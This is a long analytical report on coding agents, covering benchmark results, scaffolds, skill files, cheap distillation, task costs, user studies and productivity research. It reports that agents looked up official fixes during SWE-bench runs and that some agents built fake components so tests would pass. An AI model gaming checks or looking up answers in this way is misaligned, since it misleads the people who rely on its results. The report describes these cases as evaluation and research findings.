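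Some high scores may simply reflect agents looking up the answers. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran agents on SWE-bench Verified, whose bugs come from public projects that published the fixes long ago. In 312 of 439 early runs, agents using DeepSeek and Qwen models looked up the official fix online. Agents using Claude models did so in 4 of 445. Liu and Han discarded those results and cut off the internet. DeepSeek V4 Flash, running in the 100-line scaffold mini-SWE-agent, then solved 22 of the 45 hardest tasks. On Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a leaderboard that uses the same scaffold, the same release solved about 40 of the 45. The gap is much smaller for Claude Opus 5, which solved about 41 on the leaderboard and 35 or 36 in Liu and Han's tests, though they ran it in a different scaffold. Vals AI doesn't say whether its agents could reach the internet, and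 other settings may differ, so looking up answers is only a plausible explanation for the gaps. That possibility is still enough reason to distrust a leaderboard on which a very cheap model almost ties with the best.

The largest open-weight models perform better. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested agents without internet access on 642 programming tasks that engineers had checked. The open-weight Kimi K3 solved 97.5% of them, and Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4%. Of the 51 hardest tasks, Kimi K3 solved 45 and Claude Opus 5 solved 50. The models could still have memorised some fixes in training.

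Three to seven months is a reasonable summary, with the longer end more likely for work unlike a public benchmark. That is roughly the adaptation window for an attacker with a rental account, unless a developer holds its model back before release, as developers sometimes do. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before the public could use it, according to Cloutier and colleagues.

### How little scaffold an agent needs

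In July 2025, the mini-SWE-agent scaffold solved 65% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, according to the benchmark's website. By September 2026, it solved 97% with Claude Opus 5, according to Vals AI's leaderboard. Nearly all of the 88 entries on that leaderboard use this scaffold, and their scores range from 8% to 97%, so the model accounts for almost all of that range. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports the same pattern for SWE-agent, a more elaborate scaffold, whose score rose from 49% to 73% when its users replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Opus 4.

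It's harder to tell how much a better scaffold would add, because an agent rarely gives identical results twice. To account for this, Liu and Han put seven models into mini-SWE-agent and two full products, Claude Code and OpenCode, then reran many of the same combinations unchanged. Rerunning changed the outcome on 13% of the hardest tasks. Changing the scaffold also changed the outcome on 13%, while changing the model changed it on 26%. On a larger set of tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 percentage points over four models.

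Dan and colleagues reached much the same result with three open-weight models in three scaffolds. The task explained 32% of the variation in success, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. Nearly all the rest was variation between runs. The model's share is low partly because all three models were good.

Weaker models seem to depend more on their scaffold. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compared a plain command-line scaffold with OpenAI's Codex. GPT-5.4 scored about 4 points higher with Codex, while its smallest version scored almost 15 points higher. A builder who runs a small model on a home computer therefore has more reason to care about the scaffold than one who rents the best model available. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found tentative evidence that scaffolds built for one kind of task can beat a general one.

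The choice of scaffold affects token use more than success rates. Dan and colleagues found that Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in a scaffold called Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports that tokens per solved task differed by up to 40 times between scaffolds, while success rates for the same model stayed within 8 points. Commercial scaffolds aren't necessarily complicated. According to *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), Claude Code runs much the same loop as Codex, except that it can start helper agents.

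A builder who can't program can improve an agent only by writing better instructions, and that may not achieve much. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, cites an experiment that automatically improved a minimal agent. Adding long-term memory raised the agent's score by 5.6 points and better tools by 3.3, but changing the general instructions alone lowered it by 2.3.

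### Kits, connections and skill files

A benchmark agent needs only a shell and a folder of code, but an agent that handles a shop's invoices has to connect to the owner's email, accounting software and bank. In 2023, a programmer would have written code for each of those connections.

Agent kits supply the agent loop, compact the record when it gets long, and can pause to ask the owner's permission before certain actions. The developer adds a goal and some tools. Finished agents such as OpenClaw require even less work.

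Tool-connection standards define how agents connect to outside services. The best known is the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic published in November 2024. To let agents use an accounting program, someone writes a small connector that lists the available actions, such as "find invoice" with a customer's name as input, in a fixed format. The scaffold adds these actions to the model's list of tools and passes any call for one of them to the connector. Ten kinds of agent and 100 services could require 1,000 separate connections without a standard, but only 110 implementations with one, because each agent and each service needs to support it only once.

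A skill file contains instructions for a particular job, mostly in ordinary text, sometimes with scripts attached. One for invoices might require the agent to match each bill to an order, set aside any that differ by more than 2%, and never pay a new supplier without asking. Usually the scaffold gives the model only a one-line description of each skill and loads the rest when a task needs it. The shop owner can write this file without knowing how to program, or download somebody else's. A downloaded file may contain instructions the owner would never have approved.

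An agent still needs credentials. With full access to its owner's mailbox, it can read, send and delete anything the owner can. Granting that access used to take enough technical work that the person doing it probably understood what they were allowing, but now it may take only a couple of clicks.

### Training a model cheaply

Few builders need to train a model, but a small team can now afford to. The cheapest method is distillation, in which a strong model, the teacher, does many tasks and a weaker one, the student, learns to imitate it. Training adjusts the student's parameters to raise the probability it gives to each token the teacher produced. Training an existing model further on such examples is called fine-tuning.

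In January 2025, DeepSeek fine-tuned several smaller open-weight models on about 800,000 examples that it had prepared with its reasoning model R1. Within weeks, a group of mostly academic researchers had trained a model called s1 on only 1,000 questions, with worked answers from a Google model. These models were trained to reason about questions. A coding agent also has to navigate a large program and use tools, so its training examples need to be complete records of an agent at work, known as trajectories.

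Good trajectories used to be expensive because someone had to plant a bug in a program and then confirm with tests that the teacher had fixed it. Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026), in *SERA*, found a way to do without the tests. Their group at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, used this procedure:

1. A script picks a function from a codebase and tells the teacher that something is wrong with it, choosing the type of problem at random from a list of 51. The teacher looks around and makes a change.
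2. The teacher writes a description of that change, in the style of a pull request.
3. The teacher starts again with only the description and tries to make the same change.
4. A script compares the two changes and keeps the second trajectory if they are similar enough.
5. The student trains on the trajectories that remain.

The comparison in step 4 uses a quantity called recall:

*recall = lines of the first change that reappear in the second ÷ lines in the first change*

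If the first change has ten lines and the second reproduces six of them, recall is 0.6, which passes a threshold of 0.5. Passing doesn't show that either change was correct. Shen and colleagues argue that correctness matters less than the skills demonstrated, such as interpreting a request and finding the right file. At the scale they tested, stricter checking made little difference to the student.

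Their student model had 32 billion parameters and solved 54% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Producing the data and training the model cost about $2,000 and took the equivalent of one AI chip running for 40 days. They estimate that reinforcement learning would have cost 26 times as much for the same performance. For about $1,300, they could also specialise a student in one codebase, where it matched or slightly beat its teacher.

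Elsewhere, the teacher model's ability mostly limits how good the trained model can get. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that developers of the best models have no stronger teacher to copy and may need reinforcement learning to make further progress. The 54% score was also well below that of models people could soon download for free. Even in Liu and Han's offline tests, a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters solved more than 70% of the easier SWE-bench tasks in all three scaffolds. So cheap training is mainly useful for adapting a model to private code or a particular job. Someone who wants to catch up with the frontier would do better to download the latest open-weight model.

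### What one task costs

An agent uses far more tokens than it writes, because the scaffold sends the whole record back to the model at every step. Suppose the instructions and task take up *s* tokens and each step adds *g* more. Over *N* steps the total is:

*tokens per task = N × s + g × N × (N − 1) ÷ 2*

Liu and Han found that the context of two open-weight models in mini-SWE-agent grew by roughly 650 to 1,000 tokens per step. If the context starts at 2,000 tokens and grows by 1,000 per step, a 45-step task uses about 1.08 million tokens in total, close to the average Vals AI recorded for Claude Opus 5. In the table below, the step counts come from the formula, and the total tokens and prices come from Vals AI's leaderboard.

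| Average SWE-bench Verified task | Claude Opus 5 (hosted) | DeepSeek V4 Pro (open-weight) |
|---|---|---|
| Steps (estimated) | 45 | 38 |
| Tokens per step | 24,000 | 20,000 |
| Tokens per task | 1.09 million | 764,000 |
| Price per million tokens | $1.18 | $0.13 |
| Price per task | $1.29 | $0.10 |

Two hundred such tasks in a month would cost $258 with Claude and $20 with DeepSeek. Cost rises faster than the number of steps. By the formula, a 90-step task uses 4.2 million tokens, nearly four times as many as a 45-step task. Agents that get stuck repeating steps also cost more. Dan and colleagues found that the typical failed run wrote 1.6 to 2 times as much text as the typical successful one.

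The difference in price comes partly from discounts on repeated text. Almost everything the scaffold sends at each step repeats what it sent the step before. Providers store that text and charge less to process it again. DeepSeek charged about 3% of V4 Flash's normal price for repeated text, while the maker of GLM-5.3-Flash charged about 29% of that model's normal price.

The gap is smaller in newer figures. Liu and Han ran Claude Opus 5.5 in mini-SWE-agent on the 45 hardest tasks, and it solved 37 at an average cost of 39 cents per attempt. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 20 or 21 at about 5 cents per attempt, converted at 7 yuan to the dollar. Including failed attempts, each solved task cost about 47 cents with Claude and 11 cents with DeepSeek.

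On that measure the open-weight model is still a bargain, but only for someone who can tell which tasks it solved. A programmer with good tests can discard the failures and pay for another attempt. But more than half of the work that looks finished is wrong, so a builder who can't check it may spend less overall with the more expensive model.

### What still takes money or skill

Money buys access to the newest models, the hardware to run the largest open-weight models privately, and the capacity to run many agents at once. A person making one small tool may need none of these.

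Skill is still necessary when something breaks without an obvious sign. In Liu and Han's tests, OpenCode did 8 to 9 points worse than the other scaffolds with one Qwen model, likely because of a limit on the length of each reply. When a reply hit the limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue and OpenCode didn't. Of the 34 runs that ended this way in OpenCode, 33 failed. An engineer could find this in the logs and raise the limit, but someone without that skill would probably conclude that the model wasn't very good.

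Writing a reliable check is difficult even for professionals. SWE-Bench Pro was a widely used benchmark when Dan and colleagues reviewed its 731 tasks, and they had to repair or remove 480 of them. Engineers spent 404 hours examining the 200 tasks that the final audits had flagged, about two hours each. Some tests rejected correct work, and others were too weak to catch errors. For example, the tests for one cache, which keeps data ready for reuse, covered only what happened when the cache failed, so a cache that never stored anything would have passed.

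Agents sometimes got past the checks as well. When they couldn't download a component that a program needed, a few built a fake one elsewhere on the computer. The tests passed with the fake in place but failed when Dan and colleagues moved the agent's changes to a clean copy of the project. Rerunning tests on a clean copy is routine for an experienced engineer and takes almost no effort. A builder who doesn't know to do this may not learn that the component is missing until the program runs on someone else's computer.

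## Who is building with agents, and how well they succeed

Professional programmers took up coding agents first, and most now use one at work. For *AI Coding Agents*, JetBrains surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026 and found that 90% used an agent at work at least weekly and 68% used one daily. Claude Code was the most popular at 39%, up from 18% in January, while Codex had risen from 3% to 16%. JetBrains sells programming tools, including its own agents, but it weighted the answers to keep its customers from dominating the results.

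These developers estimated that agents had written about 47% of their previous month's code outright, according to JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?*. About 22% of them put the figure above 80%, and senior developers were more likely than juniors to do so. The averages are rough because respondents chose from ranges such as 21–40% and JetBrains used the midpoint of each. The average shares of agent-written, AI-assisted and manual code add up to 112%.

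The survey covered only people with technical jobs. The best information about everyone else comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which each sell a coding agent and can study how their customers use it.

### How many users aren't programmers

In June 2026, OpenAI reported that since August 2025 the number of non-developers using Codex had grown 137-fold among personal account holders and 189-fold in organisations. Inside OpenAI it had grown only 12-fold, probably because many of the company's non-developers were already using Codex.

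The 137-fold increase shows that Codex was spreading quickly, and OpenAI's charts show non-developers joining faster than developers. But the multiple doesn't show whether non-developers got anything done, or how many there were, since a group of 100 and a group of 10,000 can both grow 137-fold. OpenAI also made Codex easier to reach during those months. Codex began as a command-line tool, which few non-programmers would choose to use, and OpenAI later added desktop apps and opened it to free accounts.

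The full paper, *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), gives the share of people who had used Codex among everyone who had used either ChatGPT or Codex in the previous 28 days. It also breaks Codex users down by the kind of work they did. The last column below adds up the paper's categories for general office work and personal use.

| Account type | Growth in non-developers using Codex | Active users who used Codex | Non-developers among Codex users |
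|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 137-fold | under 1% | about 38% |
| Organisational | 189-fold | 17.3% | about 30% |

Multiplying the last two columns suggests that non-developers using Codex made up about 5% of organisational users and less than 0.4% of personal accounts. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* points out that most people who use AI are still chatting with it.

OpenAI's *The Next Era of Knowledge Work* (2026), published in the same month, gives a somewhat lower share of non-developers, with knowledge workers at about 20% of Codex users and personal users at just over 5%. With 5 million people using Codex each week, that would still be more than a million non-developers. A Chinese press report, 虎嗅网's *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (2026), put the total at about 20 million in late August, citing the head of Codex. Some of OpenAI's earlier milestones combined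 Codex with another product, ChatGPT Work, so the two totals may not be strictly comparable.

A bigger problem is that "developer" describes what people asked for rather than their occupation. Johnston and colleagues had a model label each request by type of work, then classified each person by their most common label over 30 days. Anyone whose most common label was software work counted as a developer. A florist who spent the month getting Codex to build an ordering app would count, while an engineer who mostly asked for memos would not.

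The researchers checked the labels against the job titles of a small sample of employees, and the labels were right for more than 90% of both engineers and sales staff. This is good evidence that the labels are accurate for people who use Codex to do their usual jobs, but not for people like the florist. The growth figures are mainly evidence that agents are spreading to documents, spreadsheets and other office work. The number of untrained people building software could be well above or below the number of "non-developers".

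OpenAI has some evidence that office workers are making software too. In a given week, 46% of the knowledge workers using Codex asked it to write or change code. Inside OpenAI, more than a quarter of business staff's work with Codex was engineering or coding. But OpenAI's employees have no usage limits, and the company ran training sessions to get them using Codex, so they are a poor guide to use elsewhere.

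Data by job title suggest that agent use is less widespread at other organisations. Johnston and colleagues measured how much of each person's AI-generated text came from Codex rather than ChatGPT. This share averaged 26.8% for engineers and 1.9% for people in legal jobs. Codex still produced 17.6% of legal staff's combined AI-generated text, because a few of them used it heavily while most didn't use it at all.

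### Does it matter whether the user is a programmer?

Anthropic's June 2026 study is the largest attempt to find out whether people outside software jobs succeed with a coding agent. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. The researchers had a model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the transcripts for them and answer a set of questions about each one.

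One question was what the person did for a living. The model tried to infer this from file names, vocabulary and documents such as legal filings or clinical data. It was told not to treat coding as a sign of a coding job, so a lawyer who built a script to find missing clauses in contracts would still count as a lawyer. This avoids the florist problem in OpenAI's data. The model could infer an occupation in about 70% of sessions.

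It also rated the person's expertise at the task on a five-point scale from novice to expert. It considered how precisely people gave directions, what they asked Claude to check, and whether they corrected Claude more often than Claude corrected them. Because the rating is for a specific task, the same person can be rated differently from one session to the next. For example, a senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust would count as a beginner.

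Finally, the model judged whether the person had achieved their goal. The strictest measure, "verified success", also required firm evidence in the transcript, such as passing tests, a commit (a saved set of changes to a project) that matched the work, or the user explicitly confirming that it had worked.

| Sessions | Verified success | At least partial success |
|---|---|---|
| Produced code, software worker | 34% | 89% |
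| Produced code, other occupation | 29% | 88% |
| Any kind, user rated novice | 15% | 77% |
| Any kind, user rated intermediate or above | 28–33% | 91–92% |

Occupation made little difference to success, with all ten of the largest occupational groups within seven percentage points of software workers. Expertise mattered a lot, but mostly at the bottom of the scale, and experts did only slightly better than people with a working grasp of the task. The expertise figures are adjusted for each session's kind of work, subject, month and estimated value, and for the user's broad type of occupation.

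These results are compatible because "novice" describes how well someone understands the task, not whether they can program. Most people who use an agent at work probably ask for things they understand, whatever their job. Suppose novice sessions succeed 15% of the time and all others 31%. If 5% of software workers' sessions and 30% of everyone else's were novice sessions, software workers would succeed about 30% of the time and everyone else about 26%. A sixfold difference in the share of novice sessions would therefore produce a gap of only four points. The 5% and 30% shares are invented, but the resulting success rates match those Anthropic found across all sessions, with or without code.

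The study supports the empowerment view for people who know their subject, but much less so for people who know neither the subject nor the software. An accountant has a good chance of successfully automating a familiar calculation, but may be a novice again when setting up a secure customer login.

How people divided the work with Claude helps explain this. On average they made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. Knowledge of the task is most useful for planning, and it also lets people delegate more at once. An expert's instruction typically led to 12 actions and 3,200 words of output from Claude, compared with 5 actions and 600 words for a novice's.

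Novices did especially badly when something went wrong. In sessions with clear signs of trouble, such as errors or repeated attempts, novices reached verified success 4% of the time, compared with 15% for experts. Novices also abandoned 19% of these sessions, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. A session counted as abandoned if it failed and produced no code. Experts' troubled sessions tended to involve more valuable and probably harder work, so the two groups may have been stuck on different kinds of problems.

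An abandoned session is disappointing but fairly harmless. Sessions that seemed to achieve something without reaching verified success are harder to interpret. They made up roughly six in ten sessions, both for novices and for people rated intermediate or above. Many may have produced exactly what the user wanted, but others may have produced something that only looked finished, which an expert is much more likely to notice.

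### How far to trust the success rates

The expertise and success ratings come from the same transcripts, so some link between them is likely. A person who asks Claude to run the right tests looks more expert, and if those tests pass, they also count as evidence of success. This overlap can't easily explain the whole gap, because novices also did worse on the looser measure, which doesn't require firm evidence. But the gap in verified success could well be smaller than it looks.

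The strict measure also favours people with an engineer's habits. A shop owner who gets a working price calculator and closes the window leaves no commit or test results. Managers scored slightly above software workers, and Anthropic suggests this may be partly because managers are more likely to tell Claude when they have what they asked for. The model's ratings are also imperfect. Anthropic reports that they agreed with a stronger model's ratings in the majority of sessions, which is a fairly low standard.

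A session can also go well without producing code that lasts, so a success rate taken from transcripts is a poor measure of how much of the work people keep. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real sessions with coding agents in public projects, had a model rate each session for success. 87.5% of the sessions scored 50 or more, while the 50 worst scored between 2 and 15. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) notes that only 44% of the code agents wrote in that dataset survived into the final commits. Discarded code isn't always a failure, since programmers often try something to see whether it works.

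The users were also a self-selected group who had chosen to install Claude Code, got it working and picked their own tasks. The data exclude anyone who gave up during installation. The 29% therefore isn't a forecast of what would happen if a company gave a coding agent to all its accountants and told them to build something.

Controlled studies avoid that problem by giving everyone the same task. In one, *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), novice programmers with an agent submitted code as accurate as experts' but understood it less. This fits Anthropic's finding that a background in programming matters less than it used to, but the study's task was a web development exercise with a clear goal that somebody else had already worked out.

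Company ties are another reason for caution. Anthropic's researchers were studying their employer's product, and the OpenAI paper's two outside academics worked on it as paid contractors. This doesn't make the numbers wrong, and both groups reported results that a company promoting its product might have left out, such as the tiny share of personal users on Codex. But outsiders can't rerun the analysis because the transcripts are private. Anthropic has partly addressed this by letting three outside research groups design studies of its aggregate usage data.

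### Programmers outside their speciality

Researchers can examine public code without a company's permission. It shows that trained programmers, too, use agents for work they hadn't done before.

In *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, Quispe and Xu (2026) followed 5,346 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub over 28 months. Claude Code normally adds its name to the commits it helps write, so they could date each developer's first visible use of it. They compared people who had just started using it with people who would start later. This is better than comparing them with developers who never wanted an agent, because those developers may differ in many other ways.

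In the month of adoption, the number of programming languages a developer worked in rose by 2.5, from an earlier average of 0.9. The number of languages new to the developer rose by 1.2, about four times the usual monthly number. Developers who had used only a few languages started two to three times as many new ones as equally active developers who had used more.

Quispe and Xu don't claim that Claude Code caused all of this. A developer who decides to write an app in Rust may install the agent because Rust is unfamiliar, in which case the new project explains both the installation and the new language. When they removed every commit that named Claude as a co-author, about two thirds of the rise in languages remained, which shows that the rise isn't just a count of the agent's own work. But the remaining rise is also what one would expect if people tended to install Claude Code when starting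 something new.

These developers could publish work in new languages with an agent doing much of the writing, but even the most generous reading of the study doesn't show that they learned those languages. All of them could already program, so they knew how to run tests and read an error message. The study can't show whether someone without those skills could do the same. Both researchers also had ties to GitHub, whose Copilot competes with Claude Code.

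Agents were slower to become part of everyday work in established projects. *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (Raida and Hou, 2026) examined 25,264 pull requests from agents in 2,361 popular projects between May and July 2025. The typical project had only one or two agent pull requests in those three months. In 42% of projects, fewer than 5% of contributors were involved with them. When people did get involved, usually one person reviewed the agent's work and sometimes also made changes.

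A much larger share of contributors worked with agents in small projects than in large ones, partly because one person is a third of a three-person team but only 1% of a team of 100. Every project in the sample had received at least one pull request from an agent, so the study measures how heavily projects used agents, not how many had adopted them. For adoption, Anthropic cites a separate survey of 128,000 public projects, which found signs of coding agents in 16–23% of them by the end of October 2025. A follow-up found rates more than twice as high among projects created after that date.

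Raida and Hou's figures come from the first few months in which these agents were widely available, and use has grown enormously since. The figures still show how misleading early growth can be. Thousands of well-known projects had "adopted" agents by July 2025, but almost nothing had changed in most of them.

### Who makes agents for other people?

Most of this evidence concerns people who use a coding agent. There is surprisingly little information about people who build agents for others.

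Anthropic's study leaves out the sessions where people building agents would be easiest to find. It excluded use through software development kits, which programmers use to build Claude Code into their own products, and "headless" use, where a program can send the agent a prompt with nobody watching. Anthropic says this activity is a substantial share of the total and that measuring it is a priority. Only 5% of the sessions it did study were mainly about testing code or directing other agents and automated processes, and it doesn't give a separate figure for directing agents.

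Some people may be building agents in their spare time. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic最新报告摸透全球打工人* (2026), a Chinese press account of another Anthropic report, people using Claude Code at weekends do less work on the internal parts of business software and more on designing AI agents, automated trading and games. This doesn't show how many of these agents people finished, or whether the builders were hobbyists or professional programmers working in their free time.

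Skill files leave a better public record. *From Registry to Repository* (2026) collected 18,463 skills that people published in a public registry and another 23,199 that developers wrote for their own projects. Publishing instructions for other people's agents is no longer rare. But the study counts files, and one person can publish dozens, so it can't show how many people write skills or what training they have.

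Use of skills is also growing quickly. The share of weekly Codex users who ran at least one skill rose from 5.4% on 1 March 2026 to 26.6% on 11 June, according to Johnston and colleagues. This includes skills that come with Codex, such as image generation, and ones that users wrote or downloaded. A person who runs someone else's skill relies on an author whose competence they probably cannot judge.

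Companies that depend on agents have started building tools to keep track of them. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August the agents Anthropic's staff used interactively worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced, so employees were building ways to monitor the agents instead. A shop owner with one customer-service agent has far less to read, but has no colleague who can build a monitoring tool.

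## Whether more code becomes more working software

Researchers have studied how often the extra code that agents write becomes useful software by timing programmers on single tasks, counting the new versions of programs they publish, and checking whether anyone uses them. So far, they have found much larger gains in the amount of code written than in the use of the resulting software.

### Do programmers finish tasks faster?

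The best-known trial found that AI made programmers slower. Between February and June 2025, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers work on 246 tasks from their own projects, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), though the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

The 19% figure is out of date because it comes from tools of early 2025, when coding agents had only begun to spread. The gap between what the developers felt and what METR measured is still relevant because many claims about productivity come from surveys. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI tools had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. The first estimate falls in the period when METR had measured a slowdown. The two results could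 both be right, since they come from different groups and value isn't the same as speed. But METR also gives tentative reasons to doubt that the gains were as large as respondents said.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February:

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
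|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A negative number means that tasks took less time, although METR called the result for returning developers a "speedup of -18%", which sounds like a slowdown. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, corrects posts that treat 18% as a proven boost. Both of the later intervals include zero, so the trial can't rule out that AI made no difference.

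METR doesn't trust these results much, mainly because many developers no longer want to work without AI, and some refused to join the study. Those who joined had to submit each task before learning whether they could use AI on it, and 30–50% of them said they held some tasks back. One avoided any problem that AI could solve in two hours but would take 20 hours without it.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would save 5% of the time on six of them and 60% on the other four. The average saving is 27%. If the developer holds back three of the 60% tasks from the trial, it will measure a saving of only about 13%.

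METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people. One participant finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Task times were also hard to measure, because developers often worked on something else while an agent ran. Someone who runs three agents in parallel for two hours may record two hours for each task, although all three together took only two hours.

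METR concludes that the true speed-up is likely larger than the one it measured, but that its data are only very weak evidence of how much larger. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found a speed-up of 6% overall, 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25% for the developer who gained the most. The 12% figure fits METR's explanation, since AI does seem to help more on the tasks developers were most tempted to hold back. The 25% may partly reflect luck, as the best result in a group usually does.

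The participants also had a median of ten years' experience and were working on programs they knew well. An agent probably helps such people less than almost anyone else, so neither trial is a good guide to what happens when a beginner uses one.

### From code to releases

Timing single tasks can't show whether more software gets finished. Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers between 2022 and 2026, using public records of their work and Microsoft's internal records of who used which AI tools. They compared each developer who started using a tool with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week one year earlier. A same-year comparison would have been misleading because many developers who seem not to use AI use it privately.

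The table shows the estimated combined effect of adopting autocomplete, agents that work beside the developer, and agents that work alone.

| Measure of output | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180%, projects by 50% and releases by 30%. Lines of code are the least informative measure, because an agent can write 200 lines where a careful programmer would write 50.

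These developers chose for themselves whether to use AI, and a person who installs an agent may be about to start a busy project anyway. Demirer and colleagues tested for this by applying the same method to coding tools without AI. They also found that the effects followed the launches of major new models, a pattern that individual developers' plans can't easily explain. The effects could still be somewhat exaggerated, but that wouldn't obviously explain why commits grew six times as much as releases.

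Counting releases also misses changes in their quality. The 30% figure understates the improvement if each release now has more features or fewer bugs, and overstates it if developers are publishing more half-finished work. Demirer and colleagues could judge quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads.

The effects were larger for less active developers. This mildly supports the empowerment view, although a low base makes large percentage increases easier. Someone who goes from two commits a month to eight has increased their commits by 300% but added fewer than someone who goes from 40 to 60. Everyone in the study also already used GitHub, so even the least active weren't typical beginners.

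Demirer and colleagues then looked at whether people used the extra software. Since mid-2025, the number of new apps has risen sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, which offers browser extensions. It has risen less in Google Play and changed little on the download site SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of the four, and a growing share of new apps failed to attract even a modest audience.

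Perhaps many of the new apps aren't very good. People may also have limited time for apps, or take longer than three months to find the ones they'd like. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. They also don't cover software that companies make for internal use, or a tool that a shop owner makes for their own shop.

### Why extra code runs into a limit

The weak-link idea, that a process can't go much faster than its slowest essential step, explains this pattern well. Demirer and colleagues quantify it using the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. An elasticity of zero means the inputs only work in fixed proportions, like car bodies and engines, while a high elasticity means plenty of one makes up for a shortage of the other. They estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort that follows it, which is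 low.

Let *X* be the amount of work AI produces at one stage and *H* the human effort that turns it into something usable, such as reviewing and testing. If both count equally, an elasticity of 0.25 gives:

*output = (0.5 × X⁻³ + 0.5 × H⁻³)^(−1/3)*

The exponent −3 is (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25, where 0.25 is the elasticity. When *X* and *H* are both 1, output is 1. Doubling *X* shrinks the first term from 0.5 to 0.0625 and raises output to about 1.21. Increasing *X* further adds very little, because the second term stays at 0.5 however much code the AI writes.

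| AI output (X) | Human effort (H) | Finished output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.26 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1.26 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 2.52 |

The equal weights are illustrative, and the limit depends heavily on them. Unlimited AI output would raise the total by 71% if human effort had a weight of 0.2, but by only 8% if the weight were 0.8.

Software also passes through several stages, and each can shrink the gain. Suppose unlimited code raises output by 26% at the first stage, and the second stage has the same equal weights and no extra human effort. The gain is then 10% after the second stage and about 5% after a third. Demirer and colleagues measured larger gains in releases, partly because agents now also help with some later stages.

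The last row of the table matters most for what happens next. If developers use the time they save to review and test, doubling *H*, finished output can rise to about two and a half times its old level. The weak link limits the gain from more code alone, but an organisation can strengthen that link.

### Inside companies

Most firms don't yet seem to have turned more code into more working software. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026, using data from Jellyfish, a company that helps managers track their engineering teams' work. Firms adopted AI tools at different times, often because the legal and security checks for buying software take longer at some firms than at others. Chen and Stratton used these differences to compare firms that had already adopted the tools with firms that hadn't, assuming that the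 two groups would otherwise have changed in similar ways.

After a firm adopted agents, its engineers wrote 30% more lines of code, made 20% more commits and submitted 23% more pull requests. Earlier AI assistants had much smaller effects, and only the 9% rise in commits was statistically significant.

Chen and Stratton measured finished work by counting completed issues, the individual jobs that a team records in a tracking program. An issue counted as complete once its code was in use in the live product. Agents had a small positive effect on completed issues, but it was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the estimates rule out a gain of more than 12%. Chen and Stratton also checked whether teams were taking on harder issues. They trained a model to predict how long each issue should take, and the average predicted time didn't change.

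Review was the bottleneck. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and reviewers left more comments. A larger share of the changes also needed revision, which suggests that some of the extra code was worse, whereas longer reviews alone could just mean that reviewers had more to read. A team can shorten the review queue by merging unreviewed code, but customers may then find the flaws before the team does.

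These gains in code are far smaller than the ones on GitHub, mostly because Chen and Stratton averaged over everyone in a firm, including people who hardly used the tools. The upper limit for finished work is still substantial, since most managers would welcome 12% more from the same staff. Firms did have roughly the same staff. Chen and Stratton found no clear effect on employment, and could rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in firms' total workforce and 13.8% in the number of engineers.

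A randomised trial would give stronger evidence of cause and effect than the studies of GitHub and of firms, and one is under way among researchers who write code to analyse data. Anthropic surveyed 1,260 quantitative social scientists in early 2026 as the first stage of a larger study, which includes an experiment that gives researchers access to Claude Code. Its post on the survey does not include the experiment's results, which are to be published later.

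A recruitment notice from MIT, apparently for the same trial, offers half of the participants two months of access. A social science paper usually takes much longer than two months to go from idea to submission, so even a clear rise in new projects wouldn't show that researchers finish more papers.

### The case for larger gains

The best evidence that AI can speed up finished work, not only code, comes from Anthropic. METR staff spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and reviewing internal data. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

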